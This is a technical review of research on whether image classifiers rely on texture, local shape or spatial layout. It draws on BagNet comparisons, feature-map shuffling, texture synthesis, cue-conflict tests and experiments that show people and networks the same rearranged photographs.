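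Some of these mistakes also occur in ordinary networks. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple. In the BagNet, the strongest evidence for the apple came from the edges of green cucumber pieces at the top of the picture. Both networks also labelled a miniskirt with prominent lettering as a book jacket. These shared errors suggest that VGG-16 used the same patches, but do not confirm it.

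### Whether ordinary networks behave alike

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several ways. In the simplest, they correlated the BagNets' class scores with those of VGG-16 and found correlations of 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. These figures are weak evidence that the networks classify images in the same way, because any two accurate classifiers tend to give high scores to the correct class. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint.

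The BagNet paper also tested whether distant parts of an image interact. In a BagNet, each patch adds its evidence independently, so five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle. In the flamingo example, if a blank patch carries no evidence, covering the feathers lowers the flamingo score by 1, covering the legs lowers it by 0.5, and covering both lowers it by the sum, 1.5. The effects would not generally add up this way in a network that checks whether the feathers are above the legs.

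For an image *x* with class score *S*(*x*), the test compares these two quantities:

*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with all the chosen patches covered)

Σᵢ [*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with only patch *i* covered)]

The experiment covered every second patch in every second row of a grid, about a quarter of the image, replacing each with its average colour. In a BagNet, the two quantities are equal if the covered patches are far enough apart. In other networks, a high correlation between the two across images means that the parts of the image contribute almost independently.

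VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, so it comes fairly close to adding up local evidence. The deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, showed more of these interactions. The correlation between the effect of covering all the patches at once and the summed effects of covering each one alone probably understates the interactions, because it ignores scale. If covering all the patches always had exactly half the summed effect, the correlation would still be 1.

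In another test, the researchers covered the 100 squares, each 8 × 8 pixels, that a BagNet identified as the strongest evidence, and measured the probability that an ordinary network still gave to its original top class. A lower probability means the squares mattered more. For comparison, they also chose squares using four standard methods for finding influential pixels, which had full access to the ordinary network.

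| Network tested | Squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Squares chosen by the best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The BagNet found the regions important to the other network better than methods designed for the purpose, even though it had no access to that network. So the two networks rely on many of the same regions. They may still combine them differently, since covering a dog's head would also impair a network that uses the head's position relative to the legs.

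Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on older bag-of-features models mostly through better fine-tuning, without adopting a very different strategy. Their evidence supports this best for VGG-16, which also recognised most images rebuilt as texture. The evidence is weaker for the deeper networks, where interactions between image parts were stronger and covering local patches harmed classification less.

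### Shuffling inside the network

While a BagNet excludes spatial layout from the start, Fan, Xian and colleagues removed it partway through an ordinary network (*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, 2020). A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image a particular feature occurs. Before each of the later layers, they shuffled the numbers within each map, using a different random order for every map. They did this during both training and testing, with new random orders each time.

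Their main experiment used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, on the 32×32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-100. The table combines their results with the receptive fields that *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists for this design.

| Layers with shuffled input | Receptive field of the first features shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 74.10% |
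| Last 4 | 76 pixels | 74.07% |
| Last 7 | 32 pixels | 71.44% |
| Last 10 | 10 pixels | 57.05% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that later layers do not need spatial information for good accuracy, but this may be because the features already encode the layout before the first shuffle. With seven layers shuffled, a feature near the centre can depend on the whole picture. It could respond to a head above a body, for example, and the later layers could use that response without its location. When the shuffle comes early enough to limit features to 10 pixels, accuracy falls by 17 points.

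According to *Size Matters* (2021), a layer with filters of width *k* widens the receptive field by (*k* − 1) times the product of all earlier subsampling factors. By the third block of VGG-16, the resolution has been halved twice, so each 3 × 3 layer widens the field by 2 × 4 = 8 pixels.

These widths are upper limits. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) found that, in a network trained on ImageNet, units with a nominal field 195 pixels wide responded to an area only about 70 pixels wide. The late features in VGG-16 could encode the whole layout, but their receptive fields do not prove that they do.

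In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) show how spatial information can survive when a network discards the spatial layout of its feature maps. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell. The network named it correctly every time, even with 49 cells, although its last step averaged each feature map over all positions, which seems to remove any record of location. It had learned one map that responds to pictures in the top left corner, another for the next cell, and so on.

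When Islam and colleagues shuffled the order of the maps after the averaging, accuracy on the 49 cells fell to 21%. They trained this network specifically to report location, so the result shows what averaging can preserve but doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier relies on location.

Fan and colleagues also shuffled the input to VGG-16's first layer, before the network had extracted any features. Accuracy fell to 16%, compared with 1% for guessing. A ResNet-50 scored 41% in the corresponding test, but its first shuffle probably came after an initial 3 × 3 filter, which would have preserved some local texture.

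Their results on full-size ImageNet pictures cover much less of the network. They shuffled only the last 2% to 8% of the layers, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. In a variant that averaged the feature maps early and replaced the remaining convolutions, they altered up to 10% of the layers, again with little loss of accuracy. These results do not show that the middle layers of an ImageNet network can work without spatial layout.

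The effect was larger when the network had to locate objects as well as name them. When the input to the last layer of the network's main part was shuffled, the share of detections with the right class hardly changed (73.7%, compared with 73.3% without shuffling). But the share with the right class and a badly placed box doubled, from 14.2% to 28.4%.

### Using a BagNet to find another network's shortcuts

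BagNets are still useful when researchers want to trace a decision to particular parts of an image. For example, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) pairs a BagNet-33, used for local features, with a second branch that processes the image as a whole to diagnose a muscle disease.

A BagNet can also help researchers find weaknesses in a network whose internal workings they cannot inspect. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether street scenes from a driving dataset contained a car, then looked only at its answers. As a proxy, they trained a BagNet with 17-pixel patches on the same task. The two networks reached almost the same accuracy, 97.5% for the ResNet and 97.0% for the BagNet.

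Using a map that labels every pixel, the researchers searched for patches that contained no part of a car but whose evidence for "car" was in the top 1%. Some of these patches showed rubbish bins or the edge of a kerb. They then copied each patch to 198 positions in the picture it came from and used the ResNet-50 to classify every version. On pictures without cars, the network's rate of false "car" classifications rose from 10% to 20%.

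Pasting in any patch creates false edges and covers part of the scene, so Rosenzweig and colleagues repeated the test with other patches. These are the average numbers of positions, out of 198, at which the patch caused the ResNet-50 to make a mistake:

| Inserted patch | Positions causing a mistake |
|---|---|
| Shortcut patch found by the BagNet | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
| Shortcut patch filled with its average colour | 8.0 |
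| Shortcut patch with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

Edges and colour account for some of the effect, but most of it depends on the patch's intact content. The BagNet's patches also caused considerably more mistakes than random ones, though random patches still caused more than half as many. A BagNet is therefore a useful guide to where a black-box model may fail, but each candidate still needs to be tested on that model.

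The position of the inserted patch also mattered. The ResNet-50 made most of its mistakes when the patch was low in the picture, where cars usually are, and especially when it was on the side of the oncoming lane. Patches above street level had almost no effect. The network evidently combined local cues with their location, and a BagNet proxy cannot be used to find shortcuts that depend on both.

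### Solving a task without layout and using it anyway

In the driving experiment, the BagNet, which cannot use large-scale layout, had almost the same accuracy as the ResNet-50, which was sensitive to location. The BagNet's high score is therefore not evidence that the ResNet-50 ignored layout.

Fan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network with its last four layers shuffled, and it was as accurate as an ordinary one. When they shuffled the same layers in the ordinary network only at testing, its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 23.5%. The ordinary network had learned to depend on an arrangement that the task did not require. Part of the drop may instead have come from shuffling each map in a different order, which also separates features that belong to the same place.

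Brendel and Bethge propose using BagNets to set a lower bound on the accuracy achievable on a task using only image patches of a given size. The bound describes the dataset, and a better local network could raise it. To learn whether another network uses layout, researchers have to test it on images where layout matters.

Tests with rearranged tiles can reveal differences between networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on class labels and the other, SigLIP, on images with text. The label-trained transformer had a top-1 accuracy of 76.4% on ImageNet, and SigLIP had 75.0%. On pairs of pictures made by arranging the same tiles differently, the label-trained transformer recognised both pictures in 24% of the pairs, and SigLIP did so in 78%. BagNets score near chance on these pairs.

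## Synthetic images that separate texture from shape

A shuffled tile can contain both fur and an eye, so accuracy on shuffled tiles cannot show whether a classifier relies on texture or on small object parts. Researchers have tried to separate these cues by generating new images. Some of these images reproduce a photograph's texture without its layout, and others combine the outline of one object with the surface of another.

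### Describing a texture with a Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a method that starts from the feature maps of a trained network. They used VGG-19, which has the same design as VGG-16 with three more convolutional layers. For each pair of feature maps in a layer, the method multiplies the two values at every position and adds up the products:

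*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the value of map *i* at position *k*. The table of all these sums is the layer's Gram matrix. In this invented example, one map responds to stripes and the other to orange:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Product | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

If the striped orange region moves from position 1 to position 4, the sum is still 7. If the stripes stay in place and the orange moves to positions without stripes, the sum falls to 0. The Gram matrix therefore records that stripes and orange occur together, but not where. Dividing by the number of positions turns the sum into an average.

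Texture synthesis preserves any arrangement that fits inside a feature's receptive field. For example, a single feature might respond to an eye above a muzzle. Gatys and colleagues used layers up to VGG-19's fourth pooling layer, where the nominal receptive field is 124 pixels wide. They found that larger regions of the original image stayed intact as they added more layers.

A little information about absolute position also survives. One source picture had a yellow box near the bottom left corner, and the box reappeared there in the synthesised versions. Some of VGG-19's feature maps respond only at the edges of the image, possibly because the network pads the border with zeros.

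### Fitting a new image

To synthesise an image, the computer starts with random pixels and passes them through the same network. It then compares the new image's Gram matrices, *Ĝ*, with those of the original:

*L* = Σₗ *w*ₗ/(4*N*ₗ²*M*ₗ²) Σᵢⱼ (*G*ᵢⱼ − *Ĝ*ᵢⱼ)²

For each layer *l*, *N*ₗ is the number of feature maps, *M*ₗ is the number of positions and *w*ₗ is the weight given to the layer. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect *L*, adjusts the pixels to reduce *L*, and repeats this many times without changing the network.

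When the method used only the lowest layer, the result looked much like noise. When it used all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the new textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, although it sometimes failed on very regular patterns such as brick walls. It turned a photograph of an object into a jumble of its pieces. Researchers still use versions of this method, for example in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

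The full description of one texture contains about 852,000 numbers, more than the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 colour image. Gatys and colleagues found that 177,000 numbers worked almost as well. Even so, the description can preserve much about a particular picture besides its surface patterns.

They also trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of the last pooling layer. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the whole network. This does not show that texture is enough, because the nominal receptive fields in that layer are 268 pixels wide. Its features can already encode the arrangement of the entire picture, as in the shuffled VGG-16 of Fan and colleagues.

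### Why two texture tests disagree

Brendel and Bethge used this kind of synthesis to turn ImageNet photographs into textures, then classified them with VGG-16. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021), Ge, Mishra and colleagues created ImageNet-Texture, which contains a texture version of every ImageNet picture. A ResNet-50 scored 9.3% on it.

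| | Texturised images | ImageNet-Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the texture | Whole photograph | Two small patches |
| Method | Matching the features of a network | Copying pixels that have similar neighbours |
| Network tested | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy | 79.4%, almost certainly top-5 | 9.3%, probably top-1 |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. VGG-16's 90.1% on the original photographs is close to its usual top-5 accuracy of 90.4% and far above its top-1 accuracy of 71.6%, which suggests that it is a top-5 score. On ordinary photographs, AlexNet has a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% and a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%. If top-5 and top-1 accuracy are related in the same way for texturised images, VGG-16's top-1 accuracy on them would be around 57%, which is still six times 9.3%.

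The ImageNet-Texture images also contain much less of the original. Their source patches are usually 96 pixels wide, with one taken from the centre of the photograph and one from a random place. Together the patches cover at most 37% of a 224 × 224 image, and less of a larger photograph, so they may miss a bird's beak or a car's wheels. The Gram matrices, by contrast, summarise every part of the picture and can keep fairly large parts whole.

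The texturised images also favour VGG-16, the network that Brendel and Bethge tested. The synthesis adjusts pixels until the features of VGG-19 have the target statistics. The two networks have nearly the same design and were trained on the same photographs, so they probably compute similar features. The images therefore preserve much of what VGG-16 uses, even if they lose details that a person or another network would need. Testing ResNet-50 on the same images would show how much this similarity matters. Brendel and Bethge note that the synthesis does not work with ResNet features, so there is no equivalent set of images fitted to a ResNet.

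The choice of network probably matters less. On ImageNet-Texture, VGG networks generally did better than the other networks tested, but ResNet-50's 9.3% was also relatively high.

Accuracy varied widely between classes around that average. ResNet-50 scored over 50% on 15 classes, including window screens and rapeseed, which have little definite shape. On 343 classes it scored below 2.5%, or at most one correct answer in 50. Small samples of surface pattern are thus enough to identify a few classes but nearly useless for many others. The 79.4% result, by contrast, shows that VGG-16 can often still classify pictures after fairly large pieces of them are rearranged.

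### Giving a cat the skin of an elephant

In 2016, the group that developed the synthesis extended it to style transfer, which takes the layout from one picture and the texture from another. The new image minimises

*L* = *αL*(content) + *βL*(texture)

The content term compares feature values with those of the first picture position by position, which keeps the contours in place. The texture term compares Gram matrices with those of the second picture. The weights *α* and *β* set the balance between the two terms.

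*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer to create cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. In one example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71.1% probability. Its top answer for the altered image was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and no cat was among its top three.

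They had also tested the networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less often than people did. But these simpler images look very different from the training photographs. Cue-conflict images are closer to natural photographs and still force a choice between texture and shape.

The experiment used source images of 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 everyday categories. Four networks had recognised all of these source images. Each pairing of a shape category with a texture category had five synthetic images, for a total of 1,280. Shape and texture belonged to the same category in 80 of them and conflicted in the other 1,200.

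Ten people saw each image briefly (for 200 milliseconds according to the paper's appendix, or 300 according to its main text), followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The main measure was shape bias:

shape bias = *n*(shape) / (*n*(shape) + *n*(texture))

Here *n*(shape) and *n*(texture) are the numbers of images classified by each cue.

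| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A second group of participants, told to ignore texture, gave almost the same answers as the first. A third group was told to ignore shape and name the texture, but still had a substantial shape bias.

### Images classified by neither cue

Shape bias leaves out every image that an observer classifies by neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give separate scores for shape and texture, which show how much this can hide. Two of their AlexNets had almost identical shape bias. One had learned its features from class labels, and the other from matching altered copies of the same picture. Converted to numbers of images out of 1,200, their results were:

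| | Trained on labels | Trained on altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Classified by shape | 210 | 151 |
| Classified by texture | 494 | 354 |
| Classified by neither | 496 | 695 |
| Shape bias | 29.8% | 29.9% |

The second network missed both cues in 58% of the images, compared with 41% for the first.

Shape bias can also rise when a network recognises shape hardly any better. A ResNet-50 that learned its features by predicting how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. The rotation-trained network classified 14.2% of the images by shape and 29.8% by texture, while the label-trained network classified 13.5% by shape and 48.2% by texture. The higher shape bias therefore came almost entirely from classifying fewer images by texture.

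How shape bias is averaged also affects the result. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) calculates shape bias for each category and usually reports the median. This limits the influence of a few unusual categories, but the median can differ from a single ratio calculated over all the images.

### Training that changes the bias

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that training on ImageNet encouraged networks to use texture. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The network's shape bias was 81%.

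Results from BagNets, which can use only small patches of an image, confirm that stylising the photographs removed much of the local evidence. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones. A full ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%, respectively.

The paper attributes better robustness to greater use of shape, but its results on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, only partly support this. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised pictures had a corruption error of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on ordinary pictures. The network trained only on stylised pictures had an error of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary one despite its high shape bias. The greater variety of training pictures may explain the improvement better than shape bias.

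Hermann and colleagues then showed that simpler augmentation could also reverse the bias. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in percent. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
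| Noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Larger crops | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Augmentation applied more often | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Shape recognition also improved here, from 11.7% to 38.3%. Crop size made a large difference. Ordinary training uses random crops as small as 8% of a picture, which often cut off most of an object's outline. The larger crops in this experiment contained at least 64% of the picture.

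Changing the architecture had less effect. A ResNet-50 with local attention in place of convolutions had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the training data matter most.

They also found that networks with a texture bias still encode shape. They took a ResNet-50 trained on central crops of ImageNet pictures instead of random crops, and trained a linear classifier on its last convolutional features to identify the shape in cue-conflict images. The classifier was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The features contained far more information about shape than the network's answers reflected.

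Texture may be especially useful on ImageNet because many of its classes, such as breeds of dog, have similar outlines. Ge, Mishra and colleagues raised networks' shape bias by training them to separate each picture from a jumble of its own patches. At one setting, accuracy in naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy in recognising that the animal was a dog fell only from 97.8% to 97.7%.

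### Objections to the cue-conflict experiment

The texture in a cue-conflict image covers the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours the texture class, because convolutional networks add up local evidence from the whole picture.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect by fading the backgrounds to white. They checked whether a network's internal vector for an image was closer to that of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture, rather than asking for a label. With the original backgrounds, the ordinary ResNet-50 matched by shape only 2% of the time. With white backgrounds, it did so slightly more than half the time, and the vision transformers reached 70% to 80%.

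Their procedure may account for some of these high scores. The matching shapes came from the same source photograph and were in the same position, and even untrained ResNet-50s tended to match by shape. But when the researchers moved the objects to random positions, every network still matched by shape more than half the time. A white background also makes the outline easier to detect and weakens the texture cue.

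Doshi and colleagues found a similar effect across 86 models. Removing the texture from the background raised an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested silhouettes filled with texture on a white background. On these images, the networks' texture bias was weaker, and people still favoured shape. Background texture therefore makes the networks' bias look stronger, but it cannot alone explain why people and networks classified the same images so differently.

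Another objection is that the textures contain contours. The "bottle texture", for example, came from photographs of many bottles side by side, each with its own outline. Burgert and colleagues point out that such textures carry colour and local shape into the new image. Kim and colleagues, who made the REFINED-BIAS images described below, found that networks' accuracy on the texture cue was partly correlated with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings.

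Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that their textures could contain small shapes. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and a crowd of bottles fits that definition. Under that definition, the experiment compares repeated local features with a single overall shape, and its result remains valid. But the result does not show that the networks favoured surface patterns, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks may have relied mainly on local shape.

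The icons that participants clicked may have raised the human score of 95.9%. They were silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged participants to match outlines when they were unsure. The groups with other instructions used the same icons, so their results do not remove this concern. Repeating the experiment with written category names would measure the icons' effect. The icons probably did not create the preference for shape, however. Tartaglini and colleagues describe experiments in which children from about the age of two apply a new word to objects of the same shape, rather than the same texture or colour.

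### How well people recognise the cues

People might also answer by shape because they cannot identify the texture. Kim and colleagues tested this with 88 participants, who each classified 100 images, half by shape and half by texture. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the average share of participant pairs that gave the same answer, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

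| Images | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A kappa of 0.29 means participants often disagreed about the texture in a cue-conflict image, although kappa measures agreement rather than correctness. In the 2018 experiment, people recognised almost all of the original texture photographs, so style transfer probably made the textures harder to identify. Some of the human shape bias may therefore come from unclear textures.

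REFINED-BIAS, published by Kim and colleagues in 2026, has 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately. Ten of its classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Its sensitivity score averages 1/*r* over the images, where *r* is the rank of the correct class among all of the network's classes. The correct class therefore adds to the score even when it isn't the top answer, counting as 0.5 in second place and 0.01 in hundredth. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

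By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But Kim and colleagues chose classes and images to make the two cues about equally recognisable. A score near 0.5 partly reflects that choice, so the test is better suited to comparing networks than to deciding whether they favour texture in general.

The two sets of images also give different results for adversarial training, which greatly increased the preference for shape on cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues count the lack of effect in favour of their test because they expected none. However, the adversarially trained networks described earlier did much better than ordinary ones on pictures reduced mainly to contours, which is a reason to expect some increase.

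### Results for recent models

Ordinary training on ImageNet still produces a low shape bias. A ResNet-34 trained this way in *The Shape of Events* (2026) scored 0.21, close to the ResNet-50 of 2018. Training with text seems to increase shape bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks trained with language, tested on cue-conflict images made from a collection of small photographs.

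For larger models, the result can depend on the test. Kim and colleagues examined three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Only one version had a statistically significant preference for shape on the cue-conflict images, but all three did on REFINED-BIAS. Three versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, had a significant preference for shape on both tests. A significant preference is reliably above one half but may still be small.

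Shape bias also only roughly indicates whether a model can use the arrangement of parts. Across the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, it correlated at 0.64 with the ability to recognise both pictures in a pair made from the same tiles, so each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the tile test. The researchers often traced the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained this way to small, richly textured fragments rather than whole objects.

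Scores on the tile test also correlated more strongly than shape bias with a measure of whether a model used the object rather than its background (0.76 compared with 0.32).

### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict image shows which cue prevails when two cues disagree, but in most photographs they agree. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, and texture is worth 3 points and shape 2. It labels every cat with elephant skin an elephant, so its shape bias is zero. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the correct class gets all 5 points. Whether the network can manage without one of the cues depends on the score of the strongest wrong class:

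| Strongest wrong class | Without texture | Without shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Correct | Correct |
| 2.5 points | Wrong | Correct |
| 4 points | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first case, the network can still recognise the image if either texture or shape is missing. In the second it needs texture, and in the third it needs both. The cue-conflict test would give the same result in all three cases.

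Burgert and colleagues make this distinction between preference and reliance. They add that a cue may dominate in a synthetic image because it stands out more there, even if it is less useful in photographs. Their suppression tests, described earlier, are meant to measure reliance rather than preference.

A classifier's preference for texture or shape is still informative about pictures in which the two conflict, such as a sofa with a zebra print. ResNet-50's low shape bias suggests that it may call such a sofa a zebra. That bias doesn't measure whether it can recognise a plain grey sofa, which has to be tested directly.

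## People and networks shown the same rearranged images

Burgert and colleagues tested people and networks on the same ordinary photographs with one cue removed at a time, to measure how much they relied on each cue rather than which cue they preferred. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

### The experiment

The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each. They cut one copy into nine tiles and another into 36 and shuffled the tiles, smoothed the texture of a third with a bilateral filter, and converted the fourth to greyscale.

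Each of the 20 participants saw every photograph once, in one of its five versions, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen the original. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise for 200 milliseconds, which cut short further processing. Participants then clicked on one of 16 category names, listed alphabetically, or on "not clear". Using names avoided a possible bias towards shape from the silhouette icons in the cue-conflict experiment.

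For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. They counted an answer as correct if the right category's total was more than 0.5. The table gives relative accuracy. CLIP, DeiT, Swin and ViT are transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Observer | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
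| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
| Swin | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 | 0.961 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.437 | 0.815 | 0.891 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.926 | 0.423 | 0.897 | 0.957 |
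| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 |

People recognised about 74% of the pictures with 36 shuffled tiles, compared with 6.25% for guessing. But the photographs were easy, and a tile 37 pixels wide can show a whole eye or beak. People might do little better than guessing, as Qin and colleagues assumed, if the tiles were much smaller or there were 1,000 classes to choose from.

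The differences between people and the ResNet-50 with basic training were statistically significant for all four alterations. The paper also reports effect sizes between 8.7 and 39.8; values above 0.8 usually count as large. These effect sizes divide a difference by a standard deviation, which here measures the spread among only four averages, each apparently based on 800 answers from five people. Such averages vary very little, so the effect sizes don't indicate how much individual people differ from the network.

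### How close CLIP comes to people

CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except grey, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with text encourages more human-like use of features. However, DeiT, which was trained without text, reached 0.730 on 36 tiles, only about three points behind CLIP. CLIP and people could also have similar averages without recognising the same pictures.

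The 0.5 threshold accounts for much of the gap between people and some networks. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2's relative accuracy on 36 tiles rose from 0.647 to 0.748, 1.5 points below people. Neither rule matches the human task exactly, because participants could decline to answer by clicking "not clear".

### Whether the networks rely on local shape

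The argument for local shape rests mainly on the ResNet-50 with basic training. It lost 17% of its accuracy with nine tiles, 20% with smoothed texture and 72% with 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues infer that this network depends heavily on local shape, and that the apparent texture bias in the cue-conflict experiment may have reflected the same dependence.

Further support came from tests that removed two cues at once from several collections of ordinary photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained and worse when only texture remained. But the "shape only" pictures still contained some texture, because they had been made with the same bilateral filter, which doesn't remove all of it.

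The comparison between shape and texture reverses with nine tiles. Eleven of the 12 networks, all except EfficientNet, lost more accuracy from smoothing than from the nine-tile shuffle. The conclusion therefore depends on what the finer grid destroys.

The finer grid cuts up many more object parts. If a part is 30 pixels wide and equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, it has a 48% chance of staying whole with nine tiles and a 5% chance with 36. Its seams are also 2.5 times as long. Many contours and parts smaller than 37 pixels still survive, so the 36-tile shuffle does not remove all local shape.

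The shuffle also breaks up coarse texture. If a pattern repeats every 30 pixels, as a giraffe's patches might in a close photograph, a 37-pixel tile holds little more than one repeat. The researchers' texture score stayed at 1.000 after this shuffle, but it would hardly reflect this damage because it measures contrast within 11-pixel windows and the strength of fine patterns. The ResNet-50 may therefore have needed medium-sized structure of any kind, including coarse texture.

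The filter was also a weaker alteration than the shuffle, as in the class-by-class comparison. Dividing each loss of accuracy by the fall in the corresponding shape or texture score roughly corrects for this, giving 72/0.82 ≈ 88 for shape and 20/0.48 ≈ 42 for texture. The figure for shape is still larger, but by a factor of about two rather than three and a half. This correction assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the scores and that the two scores are comparable.

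A stronger filter would not solve the problem, because it would also remove more shape. Gaussian blur lowered the texture score to 0.35 but also lowered the shape score to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter.

The choice of photographs may also have affected the result. The researchers selected those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, adding some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. These photographs probably contain strong examples of the cues a ResNet-50 uses, so those cues may matter less in ordinary pictures than they did in the experiment. Selection does not explain why shuffling hurt more than smoothing, though, because shuffling also hurt more on average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

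### What modern training changed

Modern training raised the ResNet-50's relative accuracy on 36 tiles from 0.276 to 0.618. Burgert and colleagues interpret this as reduced reliance on local shape, but they acknowledge that some augmentations resemble the shuffle. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and trains the network to assign each label a probability in proportion to its photograph's share of the image. The network has to recognise objects from fragments with straight edges created by the cutting, much as it does in the shuffle test.

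The researchers' lists of training settings fit this explanation. All eight networks listed as using CutMix kept at least 43.7% of their accuracy on 36 tiles, and the four without it kept at most 42.3%. This isn't proof, because the networks differ in many other ways and the researchers compiled the settings from several sources.

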